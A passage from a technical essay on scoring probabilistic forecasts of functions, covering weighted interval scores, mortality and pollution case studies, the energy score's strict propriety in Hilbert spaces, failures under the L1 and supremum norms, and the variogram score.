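∫ IS(l(x), u(x); y) v(y) g(y) dy.

Up to a constant factor, this is the expected interval score under the density proportional to v(y)g(y). The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the quantiles of that distribution rather than those of g.

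For example, an evaluator might score only the places where the temperature exceeded 25 °C. If a place has a noon temperature with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, its true 90% interval is 15.1 to 24.9 °C. The forecaster's best interval under this rule is 25.1 to 28.5 °C, even though the chance of exceeding 25 °C is less than 5%. The evaluator ignores the place when the temperature stays lower, so the forecaster is not penalized for exaggerating.

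To focus on heat with a proper score, we can raise l, u and y to 25 °C wherever they are lower, then apply the interval score everywhere. This transforms the outcome, and the true quantiles are still optimal, but forecasts that differ only below 25 °C get the same score.

Weights based on the forecast itself are also a problem. Dividing the interval score by the stated width gives 1 plus (2/α) times the miss divided by the width, so an enormous interval scores at or near 1, the best possible value. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the outcomes, using information such as past variability or population, and apply the same weights to every forecaster.

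### Pollution by the hour

A functional time series is a sequence of curves, such as one pollution curve per day or one mortality curve per year. Researchers in this field usually give every grid point equal weight and average the interval score over the grid and over the test curves.

Paparoditis and Shang did this with the concentration of fine particles (PM₁₀) in Graz, Austria, over 182 days from October 2010 to March 2011. Each daily curve had 48 half-hourly values. They forecast each day from the one before and estimated the distribution of the prediction errors with a bootstrap, which generates many artificial series resembling the data. Their 80% pointwise intervals for one day ahead contained 78.9% of the values, with a mean interval score of 5.19. Their simultaneous 80% bands contained 83.3% of the 60 test curves. For two days ahead, the pointwise coverage was similar at 77.7%, but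 the score rose to 7.57 because the values were harder to predict that far ahead.

Their simulations show more directly how the score distinguishes between intervals with similar coverage. They generated three series of curves and predicted each with a model that uses only the previous curve. This model was correct for the first series, wrong for the second and more wrong for the third. With 800 curves, the 80% intervals covered 80%, 80% and 82% of the values, but the mean scores were 2.44, 2.61 and 2.73. All three series had the same unpredictable part, so the increase comes from using the wrong model.

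They also compared their bootstrap with an earlier method by Aue and colleagues on series of 100 curves. The earlier method's 80% intervals contained 91% of the values and scored 6.04, about twice the bootstrap's 3.05.

The domain can also shrink as data arrive. *Functional time series forecasting with dynamic updating* (2016) revises forecasts of particulate matter during the day, using readings from midnight to 2 pm to compute 80% intervals for the remaining hours. A method based on functional linear regression had the lowest mean interval score over the last 72 days. The evaluator can legitimately give the observed hours zero weight because the cut-off is chosen by time of day.

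### Mortality by age

For mortality, the domain is age. Shang (2019), in *Dynamic principal component regression for forecasting functional time series*, averaged the score of 80% intervals over 101 ages for 168 Japanese series, from the national total down to each sex in each of the 47 prefectures. The forecasts extended up to 15 years ahead. Forecasting each series independently gave the best scores at the national level, but adjusting the forecasts so that the regional ones add up to the national one improved the scores at the prefecture level.

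*Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (Shang and Haberman, 2025) forecasts how many of 100,000 newborns would die at each of 111 ages under a given year's mortality. Its mean interval scores are in the hundreds, while scores for death rates are often around 0.01 to 0.03, so comparing raw scores across studies is meaningless. The deaths in each curve must also add up to 100,000, and pointwise bounds cannot represent this dependence between ages. For example, a curve that follows the upper bound at every age would have more than 100,000 deaths.

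Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026), in *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, report a case where the score and the coverage conflict. They forecast Japanese death rates at 96 ages in 47 prefectures, one to ten years ahead, and tested the forecasts on data from 2014–2023. Two of their methods set the interval widths from forecast errors in earlier years. One uses the standard deviation of the errors at each age, and the other uses a quantile. A third, sequential method updates the widths as each new year's data arrive. The table shows their results for 95% intervals with one of their two forecasting models, summarised over the ten horizons.

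| Method | Women: mean coverage | Women: mean / median score | Men: mean coverage | Men: mean / median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 93.1% | 0.016 / 0.009 | 94.6% | 0.029 / 0.017 |
| Quantile | 79.5% | 0.011 / 0.008 | 85.1% | 0.015 / 0.015 |
| Sequential | 96.6% | 0.018 / 0.019 | 98.5% | 0.025 / 0.025 |

The quantile method has by far the worst coverage but the best mean score, partly because the mean gives each horizon equal weight. The ten-year-ahead forecasts cover only one test year, 2023, but have the same total weight as the one-year-ahead forecasts, which cover ten. The standard deviation method had only two years of errors for setting the widths of its ten-year-ahead intervals, and its scores at that horizon were very poor (0.056 for women and 0.124 for men). They make up 36% of its total score for women and 43% for men.

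The medians are much closer, but the quantile method still scores slightly better despite its low coverage, probably because the score and coverage weight ages differently. Coverage counts a miss at age 10 as much as one at age 90, whereas the score is on the original scale of death rates, where errors at young ages are tiny. A method can therefore miss often at young ages with almost no effect on its score. Shang and Jiménez-Varón nevertheless judge the standard deviation method the most competitive overall, which makes sense if coverage at every age matters.

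The same pattern appears in Shang and Haberman's results. For women, with one of their models, 95% intervals based on the standard deviation covered 95.4% of the values and scored 453. Intervals based on quantiles of the absolute errors covered only 88.6% but scored 336.

Evaluators can report scores separately for each age group instead of pooling them. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) does this for the coverage and interval score of 95% intervals from six models of weekly deaths. Separate scores show whether a model does well only at the oldest ages, but choosing one model for all ages still requires deciding how much weight to give each group.

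## The energy score, from numbers to functions

The CRPS compares a forecast's distribution function with the outcome, but curves have no natural order from which to define a distribution function. An equivalent formula avoids the problem because it uses only distances. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P, then

CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

To check this, let F be the forecast's distribution function. The distance |X − y| is the length of the stretch between X and y. A point x below y lies in that stretch with probability F(x), and a point above y with probability 1 − F(x). Any point x lies between X and X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half of this probability from the earlier ones leaves F(x)² below y and (1 − F(x))² above it, and integrating over x gives the CRPS in its earlier form.

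### Replacing the absolute value with a norm

The energy score is the same expression with a norm in place of the absolute value:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score for vectors, building on Gábor Székely's work on "statistical energy". For functions, ‖·‖ is the L2 norm unless stated otherwise. The distance term, E‖X − y‖, is the average distance from a sampled function to the outcome. The spread term, ½E‖X − X′‖, is half the average distance between two sampled functions.

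In the earlier example, one temperature curve is 2 °C too warm all day and the other is 4 °C too warm for only a quarter of the day. Both are at L2 distance 2 from the true curve. They differ from each other by 2 °C at every moment, so they are also at distance 2 from each other. A forecast that gives each curve probability one half has a distance term of 2. Two independent draws from this forecast are different curves half the time, so the average distance between draws is 1 and the spread term is half that, 0.5. The score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, whereas a forecast of either curve alone would score 2.

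When a forecast consists of a single function, the spread term is zero and the energy score is the norm of the error. Probabilistic and deterministic forecasts are therefore comparable on one scale, in the units of the outcome.

The distance term alone would reward false certainty. Suppose the outcome is function A from the earlier example, a flat line at a random height with distribution N(0, 1). A forecaster who predicts this distribution has an average distance term of 1.128, the mean distance between two independent draws. A forecaster who predicts only the flat line at 0 has an average of 0.798. In general, the expected distance term is an average over the sampled functions, and an average is never lower than its lowest entry, so the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the function with the smallest expected distance to the outcome.

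Subtracting the spread term reverses the ranking in this example. The honest forecaster's expected score falls to 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564, while the other forecaster's remains at 0.798.

The factor ½ gives exactly the right amount of credit for spread. If the forecaster states N(0, σ²) for the height and the factor is c, the expected score is

√(2/π) √(1 + σ²) − 2cσ/√π,

which is lowest when σ²/(1 + σ²) = 2c². With c = ½ the best choice is the true value, σ = 1. With c = 0.4 it would be 0.69, and with c = 0.6 it would be 1.60. Once c reaches 0.71, the forecaster could keep lowering the expected score by stating ever larger spreads.

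### The exponent β

The energy score belongs to a family with an exponent β between 0 and 2:

ES_β(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β.

The usual choice is β = 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying the forecast and the outcome by a positive constant c multiplies the score by c^β, so changing units does not change how forecasts rank.

At β = 2 the score loses its sensitivity to spread. Let m be the forecast's mean function. Expanding the square gives

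E‖X − y‖² = ‖m − y‖² + E‖X − m‖²,

because the cross term 2E⟨X − m, m − y⟩ is zero. The same expansion for two independent draws gives E‖X − X′‖² = 2E‖X − m‖². Half of this cancels the variance term, so

ES₂(P, y) = ‖m − y‖².

This is the squared error of the mean function and, like squared error for a single number, it is proper but not strictly proper.

The energy score gradually loses its ability to distinguish forecasts with the same mean as β approaches 2. Suppose the outcome is a Gaussian random function Y with mean function m, and compare a forecast that gives the true distribution of Y with one that puts all its probability on m. The difference between two independent draws of Y has the same distribution as √2(Y − m), so the first forecast's expected score is 2^(β/2 − 1) times the second's, a ratio that rises to 1 as β approaches 2.

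| β | Honest expected score as a share of the score for naming the mean with certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 1.9 | 97% |
| 2 | 100% |

Another advantage of a small β is that the score is defined for distributions with heavier tails. If the forecast is a fixed curve multiplied by a Cauchy-distributed number, E‖X‖ is infinite, so both terms of the ordinary energy score are infinite and their difference is undefined. At β = 0.5, both terms are finite.

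### The expected cost of a wrong forecast

Suppose outcomes come from Q and the forecaster states P. Let X and X′ be independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q. The expected score of the stated forecast is E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖. An honest forecaster would have expected E‖Y − Y′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖ = ½E‖Y − Y′‖. The difference is

ES(P, Q) − ES(Q, Q) = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖ = ½D²(P, Q),

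where D² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖ is the squared energy distance between P and Q. For single numbers with distribution functions F and G, it equals 2∫(F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The formula is symmetric in P and Q. A forecaster who predicts the flat line at 0 when the truth is function A has an excess of 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. A forecaster who predicts function A when the outcome is certain to be the line at 0 has the same excess. The excess of the logarithmic score is not symmetric, since it can be infinite when a forecast is overconfident. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric excess only if it is a kernel score, a family that includes the energy score.

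The energy score is proper if D² is never negative, and strictly proper if D² is zero only when P = Q. Both properties depend on the geometry of the function space, and the definition of a norm does not guarantee either.

### Why honesty is the unique optimum in a Hilbert space

In *Probabilistic Neural Operators for Functional Uncertainty Quantification*, Bülte, Scholl and Kutyniok (2025) justify using the energy score for functions by proving that, on a separable Hilbert space, it is strictly proper among all distributions with E‖X‖ < ∞. They also use the score to train neural networks. A Hilbert space is a complete space whose norm comes from an inner product. It is separable if a countable set of perpendicular functions, such as sines and cosines, is enough to build every function in it. Examples include the space of square-integrable functions on a domain and the Sobolev spaces, whose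 norms also measure derivatives and which contain the solutions of many differential equations.

The moment condition is mild. Every finite ensemble and every Gaussian random function with values in L2 satisfies it. Both the forecast and the true distribution must satisfy it.

#### Negative type

The proof begins with a property of distances. A space has *negative type* if, for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to zero,

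Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ 0.

*Distance covariance in metric spaces* (Lyons, 2013) introduces it with an old puzzle. The puzzle is to show that, for n red points and n blue points in ordinary space, the distances between points of different colours add up to at least as much as the distances between points of the same colour, counting ordered pairs in both cases. This is easy for squared distances, because the double sum above becomes −2‖Σ aᵢxᵢ‖², but harder for plain distances. Replacing the sums with averages over two distributions turns the inequality into D² ≥ 0, which means the score is proper.

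Lyons proves the inequality for Hilbert spaces by an argument that amounts to reducing functions to random numbers. Write f₁, f₂, … for the coefficients of a function f in a basis of perpendicular functions of norm 1, draw independent standard normal weights Z₁, Z₂, …, and let

w(f) = Z₁f₁ + Z₂f₂ + ….

For a fixed f, this sum has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖f‖, so the average of |w(f)| over the weights is √(2/π)‖f‖. Applied to the difference of two functions, this makes their distance proportional to the average distance between two numbers. The energy score is therefore an average of ordinary CRPS values,

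ES(P, y) = √(π/2) × the average over w of CRPS(distribution of w(X), w(y)).

Let F_w and G_w be the distribution functions of w(X) and w(Y). The squared energy distance is √(2π) times the average over w of ∫(F_w(s) − G_w(s))² ds. This cannot be negative, so the energy score is proper.

#### Strong negative type

A space has *strong negative type* if, in addition, D² = 0 only when P = Q. If D² = 0, the average of the integrals is zero, so w(X) and w(Y) have the same distribution for almost every draw of the weights.

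If the functions had only K coefficients, the Cramér–Wold theorem would finish the proof, because the distributions of all weighted sums of K numbers determine their joint distribution. With infinitely many coefficients, a typical w involves all of them. Lyons therefore chooses K so large that, except with small probability, the coefficients beyond K contribute very little to w(X) and w(Y). Such a K exists because E‖X‖ and E‖Y‖ are finite.

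He then fixes typical values for the weights beyond K. The first K weights still have a density that is positive everywhere, so agreement for almost all values of these weights extends to all values by continuity. Every weighted sum of the first K coefficients therefore has nearly the same distribution under P and Q. The remaining error vanishes as K grows, so any finite set of coefficients has the same joint distribution under both. On a separable space, this implies P = Q.

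The infinite-dimensional case needs its own proof, because checking every finite case is not enough. Lyons constructs an infinite set of points, with a distance of negative type, on which D² is positive for any two different distributions that use finitely many points. But D² is zero for one pair of different distributions that use infinitely many points: one puts probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, … on the odd-numbered points, and the other puts the same probabilities on the even-numbered points.

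#### From distances to a kernel

The theorem already follows from strong negative type, since the excess expected score is ½D². Bülte and colleagues also prove it using *kernels*, which connects the energy score with many results in machine learning. A kernel is a symmetric function k(f, g) for which Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(fᵢ, fⱼ) ≥ 0 for any numbers aᵢ, even if they do not add up to zero. Every kernel can be written as an inner product, k(f, g) = ⟨φ(f), φ(g)⟩, where φ is a map into some Hilbert space.

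The distance between functions induces the kernel

k(f, g) = ‖f‖ + ‖g‖ − ‖f − g‖.

To check the inequality, take any functions fᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and add the zero function with coefficient −Σ aᵢ, so that the coefficients sum to zero. The negative-type inequality then applies to the enlarged set, and expanding it gives Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(fᵢ, fⱼ) ≥ 0. Bülte and colleagues allow any fixed function in place of the zero function. The choice changes the kernel but not the resulting score.

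A kernel turns a whole distribution P into one point, Φ(P) = E φ(X), called its *mean embedding*. The squared distance between two such points is

‖Φ(P) − Φ(Q)‖² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

For the induced kernel, the terms E‖X‖ and E‖Y‖ cancel and the right-hand side equals D²(P, Q). Strong negative type therefore means that different distributions have different embeddings. A kernel with this property is called *characteristic*.

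The *kernel score* is

S_k(P, y) = −E k(X, y) + ½E k(X, X′) + ½k(y, y).

Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, prove that the expected excess of a kernel score is ½‖Φ(P) − Φ(Q)‖². It is therefore always proper, and it is strictly proper exactly when different distributions have different embeddings. (They leave out the term ½k(y, y), which depends only on the outcome and cannot affect the comparison.) Substituting the induced kernel gives

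S_k(P, y) = −(E‖X‖ + ‖y‖ − E‖X − y‖) + (E‖X‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖) + ‖y‖ = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

which is the energy score. This completes the proof.

Bülte and colleagues quote a definition of "characteristic" that applies only to bounded kernels, but the induced kernel is unbounded, since k(f, f) = 2‖f‖. The theorem still holds because Steinwart and Ziegel's result also covers unbounded kernels and requires only that different distributions have different embeddings. *Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures* (Ziegel, Ginsbourger and Dümbgen, 2022) defines the term without requiring boundedness. *Unbounded Characteristic and Universal Kernels* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) shows how strong negative type and the characteristic property correspond for unbounded kernels, provided the distributions satisfy suitable moment conditions.

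#### What the kernel adds

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024) point out in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* that a kernel score is half the squared distance between the embedding of the forecast and that of the outcome. The energy score is therefore never negative, even though its formula contains a subtraction.

Allen and colleagues use this to show that a mixture of forecasts never scores worse than the average of its components' scores. For two forecasts P₁ and P₂ with equal weights, the mixture's score is lower than that average by D²(P₁, P₂)/8, whatever the outcome. For example, the two temperature curves at the start each score 2 as separate forecasts. Their squared energy distance is 2 × 2 = 4, so the mixture scores 2 − 4/8 = 1.5.

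Strict propriety does not guarantee a large penalty for a wrong forecast. If the outcome is certain to be one curve and the forecaster names another that is 0.001 °C warmer all day, the excess energy score is only 0.001. Yet the two distributions have no curve in common, so they are as far apart as possible in total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Similarly, Steinwart and Ziegel prove that for every bounded characteristic kernel, when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, some distributions far apart in total variation have embeddings that are arbitrarily close. For temperature curves this seems desirable, since nobody would want a large penalty for an error of a thousandth of a degree.

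#### The other exponents

Bülte and colleagues state their theorem for β = 1, but it extends to the whole family. According to *On distance covariance in metric and Hilbert spaces* (2019), the powers ‖f − g‖^β on a Hilbert space have negative type for 0 < β ≤ 2. That gives propriety but does not separate β = 2 from the rest. The separation follows from the formula

t^(β/2) = c_β ∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−st)) s^(−1−β/2) ds, for t ≥ 0,

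where c_β is a positive constant. It is valid for 0 < β < 2.

If we set t = ‖f − g‖², the integral expresses ‖f − g‖^β as a mixture of terms 1 − exp(−s‖f − g‖²). The constant 1 cancels when we compare two distributions, so the excess expected score is a positive mixture of squared embedding distances for the Gaussian kernels exp(−s‖f − g‖²). Ziegel and colleagues prove that on a separable Hilbert space each of these kernels gives different distributions different embeddings. The mixture is therefore positive unless P = Q, and the score is strictly proper for every β between 0 and 2 among distributions with E‖X‖^β < ∞. At β = 2 the score is not strictly proper, and the argument fails because the integral diverges for every t > 0.

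### The L1 norm and the integrated CRPS

The proof relies on an inner product, and many familiar norms do not come from one. The L1 norm of a function is the integral of its absolute value, ∫|f(x)| w(dx), with the same weight measure w as in the integrated interval score. Putting it into the energy score and exchanging expectations and integrals gives

E ∫|X(x) − y(x)| w(dx) − ½E ∫|X(x) − X′(x)| w(dx) = ∫ CRPS(Pₓ, y(x)) w(dx),

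where Pₓ is the forecast's pointwise distribution at x. The L1 energy score is exactly the integrated CRPS. Since the CRPS is the limit of the weighted interval score, this is where the energy score and the interval score meet.

The integrated CRPS is proper, but it cannot distinguish function A from function B, because each forecast has an expected score of 0.564 whichever of the two is true.

A smaller example shows where strictness fails. The domain has two halves of size ½, and each function equals 0 or 1 on each half. Under P, the function is 0 throughout or 1 throughout, with equal probability. Under Q, it is 1 on the left half only or on the right half only, again with equal probability. P and Q therefore have the same distribution at every point.

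| | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two functions in P, or the two in Q | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from a function in P to a function in Q | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Expected score of the true forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected score of the wrong forecast | 0.25 | 0.457 |

In the L1 norm, each function in P is halfway between the two functions in Q, so the cross-distances are just small enough to make D² zero. The L2 norm takes a square root, which makes the shorter distance larger relative to the longer one, so D² is positive.

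The energy score for vectors is not strictly proper with the norm ‖x‖_α = (Σ|xⱼ|^α)^(1/α) and exponent β = α. In that case ‖x‖_α^α is a sum over the coordinates, so the score splits into separate scores for each coordinate and ignores their dependence. Lyons cites one such case, the plane with the L1 distance (α = β = 1), as a simple example of a space whose negative type is not strict. Waghmare and Ziegel overlook this boundary case in their review, where they state that the score remains strictly proper for α between 0 and 2 and any β up to and including α. Gneiting and Raftery correctly claim only propriety for these norms.

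An evaluator who prefers L1 distances can recover strictness by lowering the exponent. Lyons shows that if a distance has negative type, raising it to a power between 0 and 1 gives strong negative type. In the two-halves example, the square root of the L1 distance is 1 within each distribution and 0.707 between them, so the expected scores match the L2 column. Lyons adds that the Lp norms with 1 < p < 2 have strong negative type without this change.

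### The supremum norm

The energy score becomes improper if it uses the supremum norm, which is the largest absolute value of a function anywhere on its domain. This norm would otherwise be a natural choice for someone who needs a forecast to be close to the truth at every moment.

Five temperature curves are enough for the counterexample. The table lists their deviations from a reference curve, in °C, at three times of day. Each deviation changes linearly between these times.

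| Curve | Morning | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| b₂ | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| b₃ | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The difference between two of these curves is also made of straight pieces, so its largest absolute value occurs at one of the three times. The distance between a₁ and a₂ is 2, because they differ by 2 °C in the morning. Any two of the b curves differ by 2 °C at noon or in the evening, so their distance is also 2. Every a curve is at distance 1 from every b curve. These distances are the shortest path lengths in a graph that joins each of the two a's to each of the three b's, where an a is one step from a b, and two a's or two b's are two steps apart.

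Suppose the outcome is b₁, b₂ or b₃ with probability one third each. Two independent draws differ with probability 2/3, so the honest forecast has an expected score of

½ × (2/3) × 2 = 0.667.

A dishonest forecaster gives probability one half to each of a₁ and a₂. The distance to the outcome is always 1, and two draws from the forecast differ half the time, so the expected score is

1 − ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5.

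The dishonest forecast scores better, although it gives probability zero to every curve that can occur. The a curves are far from each other but close to all the b curves, so the forecast's spread improves its score without a matching increase in its distance to the outcome. This cannot happen in a Hilbert space. With the Euclidean distance between the three listed values, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.76 and the dishonest one 1.23.

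Adding more times of day increases the honest forecaster's disadvantage. If the b curves can be 1 °C above or below the reference at m times, in every combination, there are 2^m of them, all at distance 2 from each other and 1 from a₁ and a₂. The honest forecaster's expected score rises to 1 − 2^(−m), which is 0.999 for m = 10, while the dishonest forecaster's stays at 0.5.

For functions evaluated at only two times, the energy score with the supremum norm is proper but not strictly proper, because the larger of |u| and |v| equals ½(|u + v| + |u − v|), which makes the supremum distance an L1 distance in other coordinates. Gneiting and Raftery give the general conditions. For vectors with three or more entries, the supremum norm does not have negative type for any positive exponent β, so lowering the exponent does not help, although it does for L1. The same is true of the norms ‖x‖_α with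 α above 2. Whenever negative type fails, there is some distribution for which a forecaster who believes it can get a better expected score by reporting a different one.

An evaluator interested in extremes can instead take the maximum of each sampled curve and of the outcome, and compute the CRPS from these maxima. This score is proper because the true distribution of the curve implies the true distribution of its maximum.

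## What the energy score detects, and how the norm changes it

Strict propriety guarantees that a wrong forecast has a higher expected energy score than the true distribution, but the difference may be very small. Functions A and B, the flat line at a random height and the function with independent cells, are a demanding test because they differ only in dependence. Their domain has size 1 and n equal cells, so the squared L2 norm is the average of the squared values:

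‖f‖² = (f₁² + … + fₙ²)/n.

### The scores of A and B

Two random flat lines are 1.128 apart on average, so forecast A has the expected score found earlier, 0.564, when A is true.

The differences between two independent draws from B are independent across cells, and each follows N(0, 2). The squared distance between the draws is the average of the n squared differences, each of which has mean 2. As n grows, this average approaches 2, so almost every pair of draws is about √2 ≈ 1.414 apart. The expected score of forecast B when B is true is half that distance, about 0.707.

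The remaining case is the distance between a flat line at height a and a draw from B. In each cell the squared difference has mean 1 + a², so for large n the distance is close to √(1 + a²). Averaging this over a with distribution N(0, 1) gives 1.355. The score of a wrong forecast is this average minus half the average distance between two draws from that forecast.

| Truth | Expected score of forecast A | Expected score of forecast B | Cost of the wrong forecast |
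|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.564 | 0.647 | 0.083 (15%) |
| B | 0.790 | 0.707 | 0.083 (12%) |

The cost is the same in both rows because the excess expected score is half the squared energy distance, which is symmetric.

If B is true, a forecaster who predicts a flat line, with no variation over the domain, loses only 0.083. A forecaster who gets the dependence right but shifts the whole forecast up by half a standard deviation loses about the same, and so does one who overstates the standard deviation in every cell by about 80%.

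### Why dependence moves the score so little

For a forecast P and a truth Q with mean functions m_P and m_Q and pointwise standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, the expected squared distance between independent draws is

E‖X − Y‖² = ∫ [(m_P(x) − m_Q(x))² + σ_P(x)² + σ_Q(x)²] dx.

Dependence does not appear in this formula. The energy score uses the distance rather than its square, so dependence affects the score only through how the squared distance varies around its mean. If a function's variation comes from many independent components of similar size, like the cells of B, their contributions to the squared distance average out. The distance is then nearly constant, and the pointwise means and variances almost determine it.

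We can estimate what remains. Let P and Q be Gaussian with the same mean function and variance 1 everywhere, and let ρ_P(s, t) and ρ_Q(s, t) be the correlations between the values at s and t. The squared distance S = ‖X − Y‖² has mean 2 and variance 2∫∫(ρ_P + ρ_Q)² ds dt. Expanding the square root around 2 gives

E√S ≈ √2 − Var(S)/(16√2).

Applying this to all three distances in the excess score leads to

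excess ≈ (1/(8√2)) ∫∫ (ρ_P(s, t) − ρ_Q(s, t))² ds dt.

The penalty is therefore about 0.088 times the squared error in the correlations, averaged over all pairs of points. For A and B this average is almost 1, so the formula gives 0.088, while the exact value is 0.083.

In practice, errors in dependence often affect only pairs of nearby points, which are a small share of all pairs. Suppose that 100 cells form 50 neighbouring pairs, and that the two cells in each pair always have the same value. A forecaster who treats all the cells as independent is wrong about only 100 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of cells. This error raises the expected score by about 0.0009, or 0.13% of a correct forecast's expected score, roughly as much as a bias of 0.05 standard deviations would.

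A small difference between two forecasts' scores can still be easy to detect if it hardly varies between outcomes. When A is true and the evaluator can compute both scores exactly, forecast B's score exceeds forecast A's by 0.083 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.018. Forecast A gets the better score whenever the line's height is within 3.4 standard deviations of zero, which happens more than 99.9% of the time. Sampling error can make such a difference hard to detect. In the example of paired cells, an ensemble of 50 functions adds a random error of about 0.01 to each score, more than ten times the difference between the forecasts' scores.

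### Pinson and Tastu's criticism

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, gave the energy score its reputation for failing to detect errors in dependence. They simulated 1,000 outcomes from a normal distribution of two variables and compared the true forecast with forecasts that had a wrong mean, variance or correlation, using 1,000 draws from each forecast. They measured the relative change, which is the increase in the average score divided by the score of the true forecast.

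Errors in the forecast correlation had little effect on the energy score. When the two variables were perfectly correlated and the forecaster treated them as independent, the score rose by about 7%. When the true correlation was 0.8, the score rose by less than 4% for any forecast correlation between 0 and 1, and by less than 2% for a forecast correlation of 0.4.

They also report that the score was far more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance, with scales that differ by a factor of 50. That factor depends heavily on which errors they plotted, since their errors in the mean extend to about 15 standard deviations.

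For n variables, they worked out the case where the variables are perfectly correlated in truth but independent in the forecast, which is A against B. Given the outcome, its squared distance to a draw from the forecast has a noncentral chi-squared distribution, and averaging the square root gives a closed-form formula. The relative change is 7.4% for n = 2 and levels off just below 15% as n grows, which agrees with the table above.

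Pinson and Tastu call this an upper bound on the effect of wrong dependence, but forecasts with negative correlations can do worse. Suppose A is true and a forecaster predicts a function with height h on the first half of the domain and −h on the second, where h has distribution N(0, 1). The pointwise distributions are all correct. The average distance between the predicted function and the outcome is √(π/2) = 1.253, so the expected score is 0.689, 22% above the expected score from predicting A.

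They also had a practical concern about computing the score. Scoring a year of hourly wind power forecasts with 645 dimensions took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, even with only 10 sampled scenarios per forecast. With so few scenarios, sampling error can hide a small difference in the score.

### The variogram score

One response was to score dependence more directly. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, credit Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) with the *variogram score*,

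VS(P, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²,

where yᵢ is the outcome at grid point i, the weights wᵢⱼ are non-negative, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. For each pair of points, the forecast implies an average value of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p, and the score is the squared error of that average. Squared error is proper for a mean, so the sum is proper.

The variogram score separates A from B much more widely. With p = 1 and equal weights that sum to 1, the expected scores for large n are as follows.

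| Truth | Variogram score of forecast A | Variogram score of forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.27 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.73 |

The variogram score only uses differences within a function, so adding the same constant to every value of the forecast doesn't change the score. If the true function is a flat line, any forecast that contains only flat lines scores 0, whether it puts them at 20 °C or 1,000 °C and however certain it is about the height. Replacing every sampled function by its negative doesn't change the score either. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

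The number of pairs is another drawback. A map with 10,000 squares has about 50 million, so an evaluator may have to give most of them zero weight.

An evaluator can add the variogram score to the energy score. The sum is strictly proper because the energy score is strictly proper and the variogram score is proper, and it penalises errors in dependence more heavily than the energy score alone. Setting p = 0.5 is convenient because it gives the two scores the same units, so changing the units does not alter their relative weight.

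### Small changes can be significant

Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with more draws and came to a different conclusion. They used 16,384 draws per forecast and 512 outcomes, with true correlations from −1 to 1. The energy score again showed small relative changes. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5%, the variogram score with p = 1 by about 25%, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. The multivariate version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score depends on the forecast's mean vector and covariance matrix.

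Ziel and Berk argue that relative change is the wrong measure. Adding 10 to every score would make the relative changes much smaller without affecting any comparison between forecasts. A better measure is the *Diebold–Mariano statistic*, the average score difference between two forecasts divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 are significant at the usual 5% level.

The energy score did well by this measure. When the true correlation was 0, its statistic reached about 4 for forecast correlations of −0.5 or below and 0.4 or above. The corresponding thresholds were −0.4 and 0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal distributions especially well, and −0.5 and 0.6 for the variogram score. The variogram score did better when the true correlation was high.

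In a second experiment, they compared different kinds of error by choosing six wrong forecasts with the same expected loss in log-likelihood. The true correlation was 0.707. Two forecasts had wrong means, two had wrong variances, and two had wrong correlations, of 0 and 0.89. With 8,192 draws, 256 outcomes and 64 repetitions, the energy score's average statistic was between about 3 and 8 for all six, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score's was between about 5 and 9. The variogram score could not detect a shift of both means by the same amount, as its formula implies.

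Ziel and Berk also tested their own remedy. They convert each value to its probability level under the pointwise distribution, which leaves only the dependence (the *copula*), then multiply the energy score of the result by the average CRPS. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this raised the relative change from 5% to 12%. But in the second experiment, the product's average test statistics were only about 2 to 5, lower than those of the plain energy score. Calculating the product also requires the true pointwise distributions, which the evaluator has to estimate from the test data.

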